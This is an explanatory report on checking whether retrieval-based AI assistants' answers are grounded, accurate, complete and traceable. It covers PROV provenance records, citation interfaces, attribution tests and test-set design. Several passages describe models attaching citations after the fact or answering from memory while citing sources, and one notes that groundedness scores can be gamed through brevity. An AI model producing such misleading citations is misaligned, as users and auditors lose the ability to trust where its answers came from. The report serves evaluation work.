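# Checking whether AI answers are grounded, traceable and accurate, and what human review adds

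## What grounding, accuracy and provenance mean

In work on language models, grounding is the support that an answer has in a given set of source documents. Accuracy is whether the answer is true, and provenance is where it came from. A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. It learns what is likely from a very large body of training text. When given only a question, it answers from what it learned in training. That answer may well be right, but the reader has no source to check it against.

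Organisations that want answers from their own documents usually add a search step, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A search system first picks a few relevant documents from a large collection, and the model then uses them and the question to write its answer. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a test of commercial legal research tools, describes these two stages and compares the change to moving from a closed-book exam to an open-book one. If a model has to date an obscure court case, the search gives it the case record, without which it may produce a realistic-looking but wrong year.

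Suppose a company builds an assistant of this kind to answer employees' questions about leave from the staff handbook. An employee asks how many unused days they can carry into next year. The current handbook allows five, with a manager's written approval. An older edition, still in the collection, allowed ten. Here are five things that could happen.

| The assistant's answer | What the search found | Grounded | Accurate |
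|---|---|---|---|
| Up to five days, with your manager's written approval | The carry-over rule in the current handbook | Yes | Yes |
| Up to ten days, with your manager's written approval | The carry-over rule in the outdated handbook | Yes | No |
| Up to five days, with your manager's written approval | A page on sick leave | No | Yes |
| All unused days carry over automatically | A page on sick leave | No | No |
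| The limit is five days | The carry-over rule in the current handbook | Yes | Yes |

### Grounded or accurate

An answer is grounded if the supplied sources support it and accurate if it is true, so it can be grounded in a source that is wrong, or accurate without support from the supplied sources. The ten-day answer shows why a deployer needs both terms. It matches the passage the assistant retrieved, but the employee who relies on it will lose five days of leave. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026), a paper on how AI agents use context, notes that retrieval does not guarantee grounding, since the documents found can be stale, irrelevant or incomplete. Staleness is the awkward case, because a stale document can fully support an answer that is no longer true.

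Magesh and colleagues found that Lexis+ AI, a commercial legal research tool, did something very similar. It presented the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current, although that test comes from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The tool cited a different case, which was real and had not been overruled, and whose text described *Casey*. A lawyer who checked only that the cited case existed would have found no problem.

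The five-day answer written from a page on sick leave is accurate but not grounded. The model presumably guessed five because it is a common figure. An employee can't check the answer against the page, and the model's next guess may be wrong.

Correct but unsupported answers are common in at least one widely used product, Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of search results. Oumi, an AI start-up, published an analysis of them in April 2026. It ran queries from SimpleQA, a public set of some 4,000 factual questions with known answers, and used language models to judge the results. About 91% of the overviews contained the correct answer, but only 39% were correct and also had every claim backed by the cited pages. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, accuracy had risen from 85% with the previous Google model,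 while the share of correct answers that the linked pages could not verify rose from 37% to 56%. These figures imply that the share of overviews both correct and verifiable fell from about 54% to about 40%.

The size of that gap depends partly on how Oumi measured it. Oumi judged correctness only by the fact the query asked for, but judged support on every claim in the overview, so a right answer with one unsupported aside counted as unsupported. It also compared the overviews only with the text fragments that Google linked, but Google's model may have read more than that. Google said the study had "serious holes" and objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. These are fair reasons to distrust the exact percentages, but they don't explain why accuracy and support moved in opposite directions on the same kind of question.

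Published figures are also hard to compare because people use these words differently. In computer science, "grounded" normally means faithful to the documents supplied, however bad they are, and this report uses the word that way. Magesh and colleagues deliberately use a different definition, under which a legal answer is grounded only if it rests on law that governs the question. They count a response as a hallucination if it is incorrect or cites a source that does not support it. The ten-day answer is a hallucination by that definition, but a checker given only the outdated handbook would pass it. Vendors have used these words even more loosely. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, a claim Magesh and colleagues found defensible only in the sense that the links led to real legal documents.

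### What a reader needs in order to judge support

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev, Lamm and colleagues, 2023), published in *Computational Linguistics*, gives the usual definition of "support". It calls a statement "attributable to identified sources" if an ordinary reader would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to the source, [statement]". The reader interprets the statement in its context and as of a given time, so "You can carry over five days this year" is a different claim in 2026 than in 2027.

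To check this, a reader who has only the answer and the source must first work out what the answer asserts, including what "it" or "that limit" refers to in the conversation. Otherwise there is nothing to compare with the source. The reader must then judge whether the source supports everything the answer conveys, without relying on personal knowledge. An HR officer who knows that the limit is five days should still mark the five-day answer unsupported when the only source is a page on sick leave, and should mark the ten-day answer supported when the source is the old handbook. People who know the subject find this surprisingly unnatural, so the instructions to reviewers need to spell it out.

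The definition deliberately leaves out whether the source is correct. A large part of its appeal is that readers don't need to know how the model works, so two people with the same two texts can both apply it and compare their results.

### Complete

In the table, the full answer and "The limit is five days" are both marked as supported and true. But an employee who reads the shorter answer could lose the days by not asking for approval. An answer is complete when it includes everything the person asking needs to act on it correctly, so the shorter answer is incomplete without the approval requirement.

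Wording can determine whether an answer that omits a condition is still supported. If the assistant had written "You will keep five of your unused days", the missing condition would have made the answer unsupported, and false for anyone without approval. "The limit is five days" avoids this problem because it asserts so little. Studies also differ on whether to penalise the omission. Magesh and colleagues count an answer as correct even if it addresses only part of the question, so their accuracy figures don't measure this kind of failure.

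Measuring groundedness alone can lead to less complete answers. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026), a study of memory systems for AI agents, notes that a grounded answer can still leave out items the question asked for. It also reports that its own system made an average of 2.73 factual claims per answer, compared with 4.90 and 5.75 for two competitors, and that this brevity accounts for part of its better groundedness. If each claim had a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with three claims would be fully supported 86% of the time, and an answer with six only 74%. A developer can therefore raise the leave assistant's groundedness score by making its answers shorter, but shorter answers tend to omit conditions and exceptions.

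### Citation support and citation faithfulness

Most such assistants attach a citation to each sentence. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) calls the citation marker "a promise about provenance", meaning that readers who follow it will find where the sentence came from.

Citation support means that the cited source backs the claim attached to it. It is narrower than groundedness. For example, the answer can be grounded because the carry-over rule is among the passages the assistant received, even if its citation points to the page on sick leave. A reader can check citation support by applying Rashkin and colleagues' definition to one claim and one source.

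Citation faithfulness means that the model used the cited source to produce the claim and did not attach it afterwards. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin" and cites a document that supports the answer. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have known the answer from training and then looked for a document that agreed, which they call post-rationalization. The output is identical in both cases. They formally define a citation as faithful if the document is among those the model retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on the statement. The third condition is new, and showing that the document supports the statement is not enough to establish it.

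For the leave assistant, the difference shows up when the rule changes. Suppose the company cuts the limit from five days to three and replaces the handbook. Before the change, every citation would have passed a support check, whether the assistant took "five" from the handbook or from training. Afterwards, an assistant that takes its answers from the retrieved page will switch to three. One that has been answering from training, and citing the handbook without using it, may keep answering "five" and cite the new page.

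van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, argue that nobody can observe faithfulness from a model's inputs and outputs alone, because a model can write the same words whether it read them or remembered them. That seems right for a single answer. Experimenters can learn something by altering the documents and running the model again, and with such tests Wallat and colleagues found up to 57% of citations post-rationalised, while Khan and Bhuyan, using a small open model, put the figure at roughly one in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. A reviewer at the company, who has one answer and one handbook page, cannot run that kind of test by reading.

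An unfaithful citation can still be useful. Wallat and colleagues point out that some systems write the answer first and then search for a supporting document, which makes their citations unfaithful by design. If the document does support the claim, the employee can use it to verify the claim, but cannot infer that the system based its answer on it.

The word "attribution" covers several of these ideas, so scores with that name can measure different things. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) separates three tasks that researchers have treated as one: finding the passage a sentence came from, judging whether cited evidence supports a generated answer, and checking a short claim against evidence. In one of its tests of passage-finding, a score based on similarity of meaning ranked the right passage first about 94% of the time, while a model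 trained to judge whether one text implies another did so only 58.5% of the time. Models of the second kind did better at checking short claims. A buyer therefore learns little from a vendor's high "attribution score" without knowing which task it measures.

### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Reading every answer against its sources is slow, so many deployers use a checker, an automatic system that judges whether a source supports a claim. The checker is often a language model. It can make two kinds of mistake: accepting a claim the source doesn't support, or rejecting one it does. To count these mistakes, someone has to compare the checker's verdicts with gold labels, which are careful human judgments used as the reference. For example, HR staff could label 200 claims from the leave assistant and compare their labels with the checker's verdicts on the same claims.

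| | Grounded, by gold label | Ungrounded, by gold label | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Checker passes the claim | 144 | 12 | 156 |
| Checker flags the claim | 16 | 28 | 44 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly grounded claims that the checker passes, here 144 out of 160, or 90%. Specificity is the share of truly ungrounded claims that it flags, here 28 out of 40, or 70%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the two terms the same way for a model that marks answers correct or incorrect. Some work on error detection treats the error as the "positive" case, which swaps the names, so the counts are worth checking before comparing two products.

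The catch rate is the share of real errors that a check flags. For a grounding checker, the errors are ungrounded claims, so the catch rate equals the specificity, 70%. The term is useful because it also applies to people. An HR officer who marks six of the ten errors in a set of answers has a catch rate of 60%. The catch rate depends on what counts as an error. If a flawless grounding checker has only the outdated handbook to compare with, it will pass every claim the assistant copied correctly from that handbook, so its catch rate for errors caused by the old edition is zero.

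People tend to quote the pass rate, which is different from all of these measures. The checker passed 156 of 200 claims, or 78%, which is close to the 80% that were actually grounded. This was luck, because the 12 ungrounded claims it passed offset most of the 16 grounded claims it rejected. If the assistant got worse and only half of its claims were grounded, the same checker would pass 90 of the 100 grounded claims and 30 of the 100 ungrounded ones, so its pass rate would be 60%. Lee and colleagues give the extreme case of a judge with perfect sensitivity and zero specificity, which passes 100% of claims however many are grounded.

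### Five questions for the deployer

Before the company tells employees they can rely on the leave assistant, it has to answer five questions, each needing different evidence.

- Is the answer supported? A careful reader can settle this with the answer and the retrieved passages.
- Is it true? That takes someone who knows the rule in force, or at the very least a check that the handbook in the collection is the current edition.
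- Is it complete? Someone has to decide which conditions an employee needs, preferably before seeing what the assistant wrote.
- Where did it come from? The company needs a provenance record, a stored account of the handbook edition, the passages, the model and its settings, and the people involved. Reconstructing this months later is often impossible.
- Who checked it, and against what? An HR officer who read the answer for tone has not checked the number of days.

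## Recording where an answer came from

Suppose an employee loses five days of leave in March and shows HR a screenshot from December, in which the leave assistant's answer was ten days. To find out what went wrong, the company needs to know which edition of the handbook the assistant retrieved, whether the current edition was in the collection, and whether anyone checked the answer. The screenshot doesn't show any of this, so the company can find out only if the system stored these details at the time in a provenance record.

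### What the record must hold

The record should include exactly what went into the model, what came out, and what people then did to it, so that someone can reconstruct the answer later. Asking the question again can't replace this record, because the source documents, the search index and the model may all have changed since then, and many models can answer the same prompt differently even on the same day.

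| Item | What to store | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The employee's exact words, the earlier conversation, the time | "This year" and "that limit" have no clear meaning without them |
| Document | Identifier, version, hash, an archived copy | A link to "the staff handbook" opens whichever edition is current |
| Passages | Text and position of every passage the model received | A passage can affect an answer that doesn't cite it |
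| Search | The query, any filters, the version of the index, the ranking | Shows whether the search missed the right rule or the collection lacked it |
| Prompt | The full text sent to the model | An instruction to be brief may explain a missing condition |
| Model | Exact version and settings | One product name can cover several versions |
| Tool calls | The input and output of each call, in order | A wrong figure from the payroll system can look like the model's mistake |
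| Draft | The model's text and citations, word for word | A second run may not reproduce them |
| Review | Who checked it, when, against which documents, and every edit | Shows whether an error was in the draft or came in later |

A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. Changing even one character almost certainly produces a different hash, so a match shows that the archived file is the one the assistant searched. A deleted file can't be recovered from its hash, so the company also has to keep the old editions.

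A passage's offsets give its position in a text, usually as a count of characters from the start, and they only work for one exact version of that text. Before a system can search a PDF, a program has to extract the words from it. A later version of that program may treat page headers differently and shift every position after the first page, so it is worth hashing the extracted text too and storing each passage with its offsets.

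The search query needs its own entry because it may differ from what the employee typed. If someone asks about unused leave days and then adds "Can I keep them?", the system may rewrite this as "carry over unused annual leave" before searching. When the search misses the right rule, the rewritten query is one of the first things to check.

The review entry needs to include the name of the document the officer used to check the answer, as well as the officer's name and a tick. An officer who approved the ten-day answer after comparing it with the old handbook did check it, but against the wrong document, and the company can only discover this if the document's name is in the record. Since the record also contains employees' questions and officers' names, the company has to decide who may read it and how long to keep it, subject to any legal duty to keep logs.

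### The leave answer as a W3C PROV record

Any database can hold these items. A shared format helps when the search system, the model and the review tool come from different suppliers and each keeps its own log. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, has published one called PROV. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) describes the production of anything in terms of three types:

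- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a passage or an answer.
- An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. A search is an activity, and so is a review.
- An agent is a person, an organisation or a piece of software that bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity.

In the example below, the assistant finds the carry-over rule in the current handbook but leaves the manager's approval out of its draft. An HR officer adds it before the employee sees the answer. The prefix "ex:" marks names the company chose, a dash stands for optional information, and the hashes are shortened.

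```
entity(ex:question1, [prov:value=
  "How many unused days can I carry into next year?"])
entity(ex:handbook2026, [ex:edition="January 2026", ex:sha256="9f2c..."])
entity(ex:passage1, [ex:start=48210, ex:end=48296, prov:value=
  "Employees may carry over up to five unused days with their manager's written approval."])
entity(ex:prompt1, [ex:template="leave-14", ex:sha256="41be..."])
entity(ex:draft1, [ex:cites="passage1", prov:value=
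  "You can carry over up to five days."])
entity(ex:answer1, [ex:cites="passage1", prov:value=
  "You can carry over up to five days, with your manager's written approval."])
entity(ex:checklist3, [prov:type='prov:Plan'])

agent(ex:model, [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent', ex:version="2026-10-15"])
agent(ex:officer7, [prov:type='prov:Person'])

activity(ex:search1, 2026-12-01T09:14:02, 2026-12-01T09:14:03,
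  [ex:tool="handbook_search", ex:index="2026-11-28",
   ex:query="carry over unused annual leave"])
activity(ex:write1, 2026-12-01T09:14:03, 2026-12-01T09:14:06,
  [ex:temperature="0", ex:maxTokens=300])
activity(ex:review1, 2026-12-01T10:02:00, 2026-12-01T10:05:00)

used(ex:search1, ex:question1, -)
used(ex:search1, ex:handbook2026, -)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:passage1, ex:search1, -)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:passage1, ex:handbook2026, [prov:type='prov:Quotation'])

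used(ex:write1, ex:prompt1, -)
used(ex:write1, ex:passage1, -)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:draft1, ex:write1, -)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:write1, ex:model, -)

used(ex:review1, ex:draft1, -)
used(ex:review1, ex:handbook2026, -)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:answer1, ex:review1, -)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:answer1, ex:draft1, [prov:type='prov:Revision'])
wasAssociatedWith(ex:review1, ex:officer7, ex:checklist3)
```

An investigator starts from the final answer and works backwards. Officer 7 produced "answer1" by reviewing "draft1" with a checklist and the January 2026 handbook. The draft came from a model run that received one passage, quoted from the same handbook. Comparing the draft with the final answer shows that the model omitted the approval requirement and the officer restored it. A real record would include every passage the search returned and a separate activity for any other tool the assistant called.

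The record names an edition because a changing document and its versions are separate entities in PROV. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives the example of a reader who quotes a fact from an online article, which its author later changes. The author may think of it as one article, but the version the reader quoted is no longer there.

A PROV record can follow the format's rules and still contain false statements. The format therefore lets people group statements into a named "bundle" and record who wrote it, so that the company can distinguish its supplier's account from its own.

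The example record includes a line stating that the model run used the passage, but intentionally omits one stating that the draft was derived from it. The system can log that it supplied the passage, but it cannot log whether the passage made a difference. W3C illustrates the difference with an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas, so the painting does not derive from that paint. PROV-DM doesn't specify how to establish derivation and leaves that to whoever writes the record. For the leave assistant, whether the draft was derived from the passage is the question of citation faithfulness.

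### Ways of attaching a source

The simplest method is to ask the model to write citations into its answer. The model generates these citations like any other text, so they may not point to real sections. Software can easily check that a cited section exists or that a link opens, but passing these checks doesn't show that the source supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) found that links from leading models nearly always worked, but the claims attached to them were often unsupported.

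Some model providers return citations as structured data instead. Anthropic's *Citations* documents one such interface, which splits each supplied document into sentences. The model uses a fixed format to mark the sentences it cites, and software then converts the marks into positions and copies out the text. For a plain text document, the result includes the quoted words, the document's place in the request, and the start and end character positions. For a PDF, it gives page numbers. AWS's *DocumentCharLocation* describes similar fields for Amazon's Bedrock service, though all of them are optional.

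This method prevents invented quotations, because software takes the words from the document. In documentation from the time of its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model, Anthropic guaranteed that citations would contain valid pointers to the supplied documents. The current page no longer includes that statement. It says citations return "the exact passages that support each claim", but the process it describes doesn't test for support, because the model chooses each passage and the software checks only that it appears in the document.

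Several details of this interface affect a provenance record:

- The document number is only a position in that request's list, starting from zero. The company has to store which handbook was document 0.
- The model can read a document's title and the notes supplied with it, but cannot cite them. If the edition date appears only in the title, it may influence the answer and never show up in a citation.
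- Citations can be missing. Anthropic warns that a prompt asking only for JSON, a common data format, may return few citations or none, and tells developers to check for themselves that each extracted value has one.
- The smallest unit is normally a sentence. If the handbook put the approval requirement in a second sentence, a citation of the first would be genuine and still leave out the condition.

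A system can also write the answer first and match sources to it afterwards. Researchers have studied this approach less than retrieving sources before writing. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) found that 18% of the methods that attach outside sources match them afterwards, while 58% retrieve them first. Matching guarantees that the source exists and that a search or scoring method rated it as relevant. But if the system wrote the answer without seeing the source, the source did not shape the answer.

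Citations added afterwards may still be more useful to a reader who wants to verify a claim. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on four datasets, mostly with one small open model. Two library experts judged that the cited sources properly backed every claim in 78% of responses with citations added later, against 69% of responses where the model wrote the citations along with the text. In both groups, however, more than a third of responses had citations that were fabricated or fell outside the reference collection. The methods also differed in more than timing, so the nine-point gap is only a rough guide to the effect of timing. Retrieval mattered more, and on one fact-checking dataset, adding it raised the citation score from 27% to 77% when the model wrote citations along with the text.

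| How the system attaches the source | What the method guarantees | What remains to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes the citation as text | Nothing | Whether the source exists, supports the claim and influenced it |
| An interface returns a position | The quoted words are in the supplied document | Whether they support the claim and influenced it |
| A later step matches a source to the text | The source is in the collection | Whether it supports the claim |

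### Removing the source

To test whether a passage influenced an answer, you can remove it and run the model again. If the leave assistant switches from "five days" to "I can't find the rule", the passage was necessary. This simple test fails when the information appears twice. If the search also found an FAQ page that states the five-day limit, removing either page alone doesn't change the answer, so both seem irrelevant.

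*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) removes many random combinations of passages from the model's context and measures the probability the model assigns to its original answer each time.

1. Divide the supplied text into sources, usually sentences. Choose a random set to keep, with each source having an even chance of staying in. Write v = 1 for a source that stays and v = 0 for one that goes.
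2. Compute p, the probability that the model would write the original answer from what is left.
3. Repeat this a few dozen times, and convert each p to log(p / (1 − p)). This scale has no upper or lower limit, which makes it easier to fit a straight-line formula.
4. Fit the formula log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … , where each weight w is the estimated effect of keeping one source.

The fitting method, called LASSO, penalises large weights and sets many to exactly zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences, whereas ordinary fitting would have needed more runs to give a unique answer.

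Suppose the five-day answer has a probability of 90% when the handbook rule is present and 20% when it is absent. On the converted scale these are about 2.2 and −1.4, so the rule gets a weight of about 3.6. If the FAQ page contains the same rule, the probability falls only when both copies are missing, which happens in about a quarter of the runs. The fitted formula then gives each copy a weight of about 1.8. Removing one copy at a time would have given both a weight of zero.

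Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with two small models on question answering and news summarization. They checked whether removing the highest-scoring sentences made the original statement less probable. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, which included removing one sentence at a time, measuring similarity of meaning, and reading the model's attention weights. When they planted malicious instructions in the supplied text, ContextCite ranked the planted instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

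ContextCite finds the sources that caused a statement, whether or not they support it, which helps diagnose mistakes. For example, if the assistant misreads "five days" in a rule about training leave and applies it to carry-over, a search for supporting sources finds nothing, but ContextCite should identify the training rule. It needs dozens of extra runs of the model and access to the model's probabilities for a fixed text, which not every commercial service provides.

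A deeper problem is that every removal test can miss a passage that the model used but did not need. If the answer stays the same without the passage, the model may have ignored the passage, or it may have used it the first time and relied on its training the second time. In both cases, the test gives the passage a weight near zero.

### Changing the source

Altering a passage partly avoids this problem, for the same reason that changing the carry-over rule can show when an assistant is answering from training. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) used this test on six small open models from two families, with 800 questions answerable from Wikipedia passages. For each answer, they looked for a value, usually a date, that also appeared in the passages. They replaced it throughout the passages with a false one and asked the question again. A model that gave the new value had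 followed the passages, and one that repeated the old value had answered from training. They set aside answers that gave neither value and excluded values that appeared in the question.

The share of answers that came from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest model to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Within the Qwen family, it rose from 1.2% at half a billion parameters to 13.3% at 14 billion, presumably because larger models have memorized more. Among the four models that cited reliably, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory carried a citation, about as often as the answers from the passages. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing from the presence of a citation about whether an answer came from memory or from the passages.

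These percentages depend heavily on how the test is set up:

- **Distance of the false value.** For one 7-billion-parameter model, the rate was 4.6% when the false date was 2 to 5 years away, 8.2% at 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. A model may reject an absurd date even if it would have trusted a believable one, so part of what the test measures is resistance to implausible text.
- **Leftover copies.** An early version of the test changed the passages but not their titles. Models that took the correct value from a title seemed to be using memory, which roughly doubled the measured rates.
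- **Objections.** The 14-billion-parameter model often gave the altered value, added the one it remembered, and pointed out that the source looked wrong. This happened in 140 cases. The 13.3% figure counts them as following the passages, and leaving them out would raise it to 20%.

Abbas and colleagues also looked for a way to spot answers from memory without rerunning the model. They tried a standard checker that judges whether one text implies another, but its scores did no better than chance at separating these answers from the others. Their explanation is that a model answering from memory will pick a citation that agrees with its answer. This holds for ordinary documents, where the cited passage does support the answer.

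It doesn't fully explain the experiment's result, though. The altered passages contradicted every answer from memory, and a careful reader would have noticed the different date. The checker gave those answers higher average support scores than the answers that matched the passages, and three other checkers of the same type did no better than chance either. So the result is partly due to these checkers overlooking changed numbers, which is worrying for a company whose answers are mostly numbers of days.

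Scores from removing one passage at a time did only slightly better. Given a random answer from memory and a random answer from the passages, these scores ranked the pair correctly between 54% and 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best signal compared the model's probabilities at the disputed word with and without the passages, and ranked pairs correctly about 79% of the time. Abbas and colleagues conclude that even this signal is too inaccurate to act on, because it measures what the model knew rather than what it used.

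Answers from memory are harder to flag reliably because they are a small share of the total. Suppose 8% of claims come from memory, and a detector catches three-quarters of them but also wrongly flags a quarter of the rest. Out of 1,000 claims, it would flag 60 correctly and 230 wrongly, so about four out of five flags would be false alarms.

Rerunning with altered passages is therefore the more practical test for the leave assistant. Before launch, and after each change of model, the company could change the figures in a copy of the handbook and run a few hundred questions. The false figures should be believable, such as six days rather than fifty, and the edit has to cover headings, summaries and tables as well as the rule itself. This measures how often the system as a whole follows the handbook. For a single disputed answer, the company can rerun the prompt with an altered passage if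 it kept the original prompt and passage and the same model version is still available.

### Adding a misleading source

Wallat and colleagues tested faithfulness another way, by checking whether a model would cite irrelevant text. They gave real search queries and Wikipedia passages to Command R+, which Cohere had trained to answer from supplied documents. They collected the model's cited answers and took a short cited phrase from each, typically two to four word pieces long, such as "Emperor penguin". They then added the phrase to the end of a document that had not been cited for it and ran the model again. The phrase alone supports no claim, so a model that uses its sources properly should not cite the document because of it.

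When they added the phrase to a random document, the model cited that document in 12% of cases. The rate was 57% for documents the model had already judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else. The paper's abstract gives the result as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful. However, 57% is the share of planted documents that the model cited in the condition with the highest rate, not the share of its ordinary citations that are unfaithful.

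The experiment shows convincingly that matching words can lead the model to cite a document, but it is weaker evidence that the model answered from memory. Command R+ wrote its answer before adding the citations, so it could have taken "Emperor penguin" from the right document and then cited the wrong one. The model also repeated the original phrase in only 63% to 70% of the new runs, and the test assumes that the added text did not change how the model reached its answer. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and say that checking it would require looking inside the model. They tested only one model, in 2024.

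The same concern applies when no search is involved. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), an audit of legal reasoning by language models, examines cases where a model cites a real and accurate authority that its verdict does not depend on.

### Looking inside the model

In June 2026 van Dort and Heuss tried to find the parts of a model that control whether it adds a citation. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct short factual questions, each once with a document containing the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an irrelevant document of similar structure. The model tended to add a citation only when the document contained the answer.

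They then used activation patching. As a model processes text, each of its components produces sets of numbers called activations. The experimenters copy the activations of one component from one run into the other and see whether the model becomes more or less likely to cite. They measured this as the gap between the model's score for the opening bracket of a citation and its score for a full stop, and expressed the effect of each component as:

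score = (patched gap − gap with irrelevant document) / (gap with relevant document − gap with irrelevant document)

If the gap is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one, and copying one component into the irrelevant run raises the gap to 1, the score is 3 / 6, or 0.5, which means that component restores half of the tendency to cite.

The decision involved many components. At an early stage, the model appears to mark a name in the question, such as "Uganda", if the document also contains it. The question was worded identically in both runs, yet swapping the activations at that one word was enough to restore or remove the citation. Activations at the answer itself, "Kampala", were not among the strongest influences, although one would expect them to be if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from there. For the leave assistant, this would mean that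 a citation might depend more on "carry over" appearing in both the question and the passage than on the assistant having read the number five.

Adjusting the components could also correct citation errors. Strengthening them by 20% made the model add more than 90% of the citations it had wrongly omitted, with almost no effect on its answers. Weakening another set of components by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. In a harder test with several documents, the model cited exactly the right set only 0.1% of the time, and strengthening the components raised this to 2.4%.

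van Dort and Heuss suggest that citing runs in parallel with answering, as a separate process based on shallow matching. This fits the planted phrases of Wallat and colleagues, but it remains an inference, since they did not trace how the model produces the answer and so could not compare the two processes. They studied one small model, mostly with one document at a time. The method also needs full access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial service don't have, and it does not yet give a verdict on whether a particular citation is faithful.

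### Training data and content marks

Readers may want to trace an answer that came from training back to the training text. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, can help with this for the institute's own OLMo models. It searches their training data for exact matches with stretches of the model's output and displays the documents that contain them. This requires open training data, which most commercial models lack. A match does not prove that the document caused the output, and the document may be wrong.

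Other tools mark content as AI-made. C2PA, a standard from a coalition of technology and media companies, attaches a signed record to a file, showing which tools created or edited it. The record usually disappears when someone copies the text into an email. A text watermark slightly shifts the model's word choices in a pattern a detector can recognise, though heavy rewriting weakens the pattern. These marks can help establish that the leave assistant wrote a disputed message, but they would be the same on the five-day answer and the ten-day answer.

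## Choosing the questions and documents to test on

To measure how often the leave assistant's answers are grounded, the company has to score its answers to a set of questions. The result holds only for questions like those in the set. If HR staff write the questions with the handbook open, they will tend to borrow its wording, and every question will have an answer in the handbook because it was based on a page there. Employees write things like "can I keep my holiday if I was off sick in November", and they often ask about topics the handbook doesn't mention.

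### Sampling real questions

The best source of test questions is a random sample from the log of what employees have asked. Before launch, old emails to HR can replace the log. The sample should span a whole year, since carry-over questions probably bunch up in December. It should keep spelling mistakes and the earlier messages in each conversation. It should also keep repeated questions, so that if one question in ten is about carry-over, about one in ten in the sample is too. Unclear questions should stay in, though testers are often tempted to drop them, because employees will go on asking them and leaving them out makes the assistant look better than it is.

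Someone who knows the rules should then write down what a good answer must contain, before seeing the assistant's answer. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes four tests of factual accuracy from Google, and the one for questions about images works this way. Human annotators list the relevant facts for each question and mark some as essential. A response counts as accurate only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing. For the carry-over question, the five-day limit and the manager's written approval are both essential. The test's automatic judge sets its threshold at half of the essential facts, which is too low for a rule with one limit and one condition.

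The expected answer also needs a list of acceptable variants. In one test, a question asked for gigabytes and the reference answer was 0.5 GB. The scorer marked models wrong for answering "500 MB". The leave test will have the same problem with "one working week" and "five days".

It is worth running each question twice. In the first run, the assistant does its own search, which shows what employees will get. In the second, the company supplies passages known to contain the answer, which shows what the model does when the search has worked. If the assistant fails only in the first run, the search needs fixing.

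### Adding the hard cases

A random sample will contain few of the questions that cause the most trouble, so the company should add some deliberately.

| What makes it hard | Example | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| The documents don't contain the answer | "Do my unused days move with me to the Dublin office?" | The handbook doesn't cover this, so ask HR |
| Documents conflict or are out of date | The search finds both editions of the carry-over rule | Five days, from the current edition |
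| The document is long | The limit is on page 12 and the approval rule on page 80 | Five days, with approval |
| The answer is in a table | Leave by years of service and weekly hours | The figure from the right row and column |
| The model's memory contradicts the source | A test copy of the handbook allows six days | Six days |

Hard questions added to the test need a separate score. Suppose the assistant gets 95% of ordinary questions right and 60% of hard ones, and hard questions make up a tenth of real use. Employees would get a right answer 91.5% of the time, but on a test with equal numbers of both kinds, the overall score would be 77.5%.

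**Missing answers.** The easiest way to make a question unanswerable is to remove the passages that answer it. *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) did this with 54 questions, giving each an answerable and an unanswerable version. The remaining passages were on related subjects and often shared keywords with the question, as the results of a failed search would.

Testing both answerable and unanswerable versions of the questions matters because an assistant that never answers would score perfectly on the unanswerable ones. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best score for declining unanswerable questions, about 95% in Japanese and 97% in English, but it also declined 15% of the answerable questions in Japanese and 37% in English. GPT-4.1 mini declined only about 3% of answerable questions on average, but it did worse on the unanswerable ones.

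*GaRAGe* (Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,366 questions and more than 35,000 passages from the web and from private document sets, each labelled as relevant or not. When no relevant passage was available, even the best model declined to answer only 31% of the time, compared with between 60% and 97% for the models in LIT-RAGBench.

The design of the questions probably explains much of that gap. Itai and colleagues instructed models to decline when the passages lacked the answer. They also invented all the companies, products and people, so the models could not answer from their training data instead. GaRAGe covers many topics and asks for long answers, which leaves more room to write something plausible from loosely related passages. A leave assistant falls between the two, since its model was not trained on this company's handbook but was probably trained on hundreds of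 others.

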